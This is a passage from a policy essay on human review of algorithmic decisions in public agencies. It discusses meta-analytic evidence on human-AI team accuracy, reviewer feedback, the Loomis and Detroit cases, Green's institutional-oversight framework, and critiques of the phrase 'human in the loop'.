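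The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues reports both kinds of comparison. It included only experiments that had measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The top row below sets the team against people alone, and the other rows set it against whichever of the two was better in that experiment:

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
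| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The top row is the relevant one for an agency whose staff have always made the decision and that is considering giving them a score. The Colorado trial made the same comparison and found that children came to less harm when social workers could see a risk score. This is evidence that officials can use algorithms well, but it does not show that they made better decisions than the algorithm would have made alone.

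A law that puts an official in charge of a system that could otherwise run by itself raises a different question, which is whether the team does better than the AI alone. The last two rows answer this question, but the −0.23 does not, because the person was the better party in some of the experiments. Adding a person made decisions worse where the AI was better. Where people were better, the team beat the people and therefore beat the AI by even more. Mandatory review should therefore improve accuracy when officials are better at the task than the model, but agencies tend to buy models for tasks where they expect the model to be better.

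These averages are a poor forecast for any one agency, because almost all of the variation between results (98%) reflected real differences between the experiments and not chance. Tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, as most official decisions do, had worse results (−0.27) than tasks that involved writing or making something (0.19). Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference, which weakens the case for rules that rely on explanations to make review meaningful.

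Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In the typical experiment, people made about 30 decisions in a single session, with no practice, and were never told which ones were right. Only ten papers included that feedback.

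With feedback, the person and model together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger among experiments that showed explanations (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). That makes sense, since an explanation helps only if people can learn when to believe it. But no experiment assigned feedback at random, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways, and the 0.30 is based on just 24 results.

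Many officials get little feedback on their decisions, much like participants in the experiments without feedback. A call screener who closes a report may never learn what happened to the child, whereas a crew in Flint saw the pipe within the hour. An agency could provide some feedback by investigating a small random sample of the cases its reviewers close and telling the reviewers the results.

Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that people mistake hard cases for easy ones, and so ignore the AI's advice when they need it most. He concludes, more radically, that officials who recognise this weakness should commit in advance to following the AI. The bail results fit his argument. But Allegheny County's faulty scores are a good reason for caution, because screeners who had made that commitment would have followed thousands of wrong scores.

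### Approving the algorithm first

Even if reviewers did their job well, Green would object that requiring human review lends legitimacy to systems that agencies should not use at all. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is pointless if it can never change a sentence, and if it can, the judge's discretion does not make the score more accurate.

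Review also shifts blame for a system's errors onto the reviewers. After a false facial-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief and the technology's suppliers blamed the detectives, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives' investigation was poor, but they had not chosen the system. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) warn against making scapegoats of reviewers for failures they could not control.

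Green's alternative is *institutional oversight*, in which an agency has to justify an algorithm before anyone uses it. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the system, and he puts police facial recognition among them. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and how far tests support the algorithm:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
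|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

Choosing where to dig for lead pipes belongs at the bottom left, and deciding whether to investigate a family belongs on the right. An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would first test the combination in a laboratory, with members of the public and then with its own staff. It would publish the evidence, seek approval from the public or an elected body, and keep monitoring overrides afterwards. A 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already sets a similar procedure for surveillance technology. A city department must publish a report and get the City Council's approval at an open meeting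 before using the technology.

Amsterdam's experience supports this approach. Smart Check would have met most requirements for human review, since up to three employees handled each flagged application. The city stopped it because of the pilot's results, not because its reviewers intervened.

It also shows the drawback, since even a large city could not establish whether its model discriminated, and a small town could not afford to try. The work then went back to caseworkers with biases of their own. Green says that rejecting an algorithm need not mean keeping the old process, but in practice the old process often stays. If people usually decide better with an algorithm's help, as they did in the meta-analysis, his default of leaving high-discretion decisions to people alone would probably make those decisions worse. Laboratory tests might not reveal that benefit. The Colorado effect was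 small, and it appeared in hospital records, which no laboratory exercise could have produced.

The best reply to his case against review is that someone who challenges a refusal can bring evidence the model never had, such as a payslip or a doctor's letter. In most of the research on overrides, the reviewer has no new evidence, only a feeling that the score is wrong. A review with new evidence could correct mistakes even if the reviewer is a worse forecaster than the model, and it gives the person a hearing, which has some value whatever the outcome. His objection that many people will not know how to ask for a review still stands, but it supports clear refusal letters as much as a different kind of oversight.

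### What the phrase leaves out

The phrase "human in the loop" may itself hide how little some reviewers do. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace it to diagrams of remote-controlled machines, in which sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions back, and a person can be part of the loop. A benefit decision has no such loop, because a refusal goes out to the claimant and nothing has to come back. They argue that the phrase makes sense when people's corrections retrain a model, but they consider such systems far from ready for serious use. Flint is a counterexample, or close to one, because what crews found in the ground was used to retrain the model that chose the next homes.

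They also misread the meta-analysis when they suggest that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. When the AI was better than people, teams performed worse than the AI alone, but those same teams gained more over people alone (0.74). If an improved model goes from 80% to 90% accuracy and the team goes from 76% to 82%, the team is further behind the model but makes better decisions than before.

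They sensibly advise asking whether the person acts during training or at the time of the decision, what effect this is supposed to have, and whether anyone has measured it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, also find the terminology "vexingly ambiguous". They distinguish involvement that helps to make a decision from involvement that corrects one, much as the ICO distinguishes involvement from intervention.

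Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, thinks that the quality of oversight depends on users' relationships with their colleagues, the system's developers and the people their decisions affect. She considers these relationships the most important part of oversight, and the usual picture of one person and one machine leaves them out. For example, an official who can get a confident answer from the system may stop asking colleagues, and so lose the arguments through which professionals learn their trade.

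Her essay is mostly theory, but Flint's lost year fits it well. The new project manager and the model's developers were barely in contact, and a rule about override powers would not have helped with that. Working relationships are hard to study because offices where people talk to each other probably differ in other ways too. King County avoided this problem by randomly assigning food inspectors to peer review. An agency could similarly pair up a random half of the staff who review a model's output, then compare how many of the model's errors the paired and unpaired reviewers catch.
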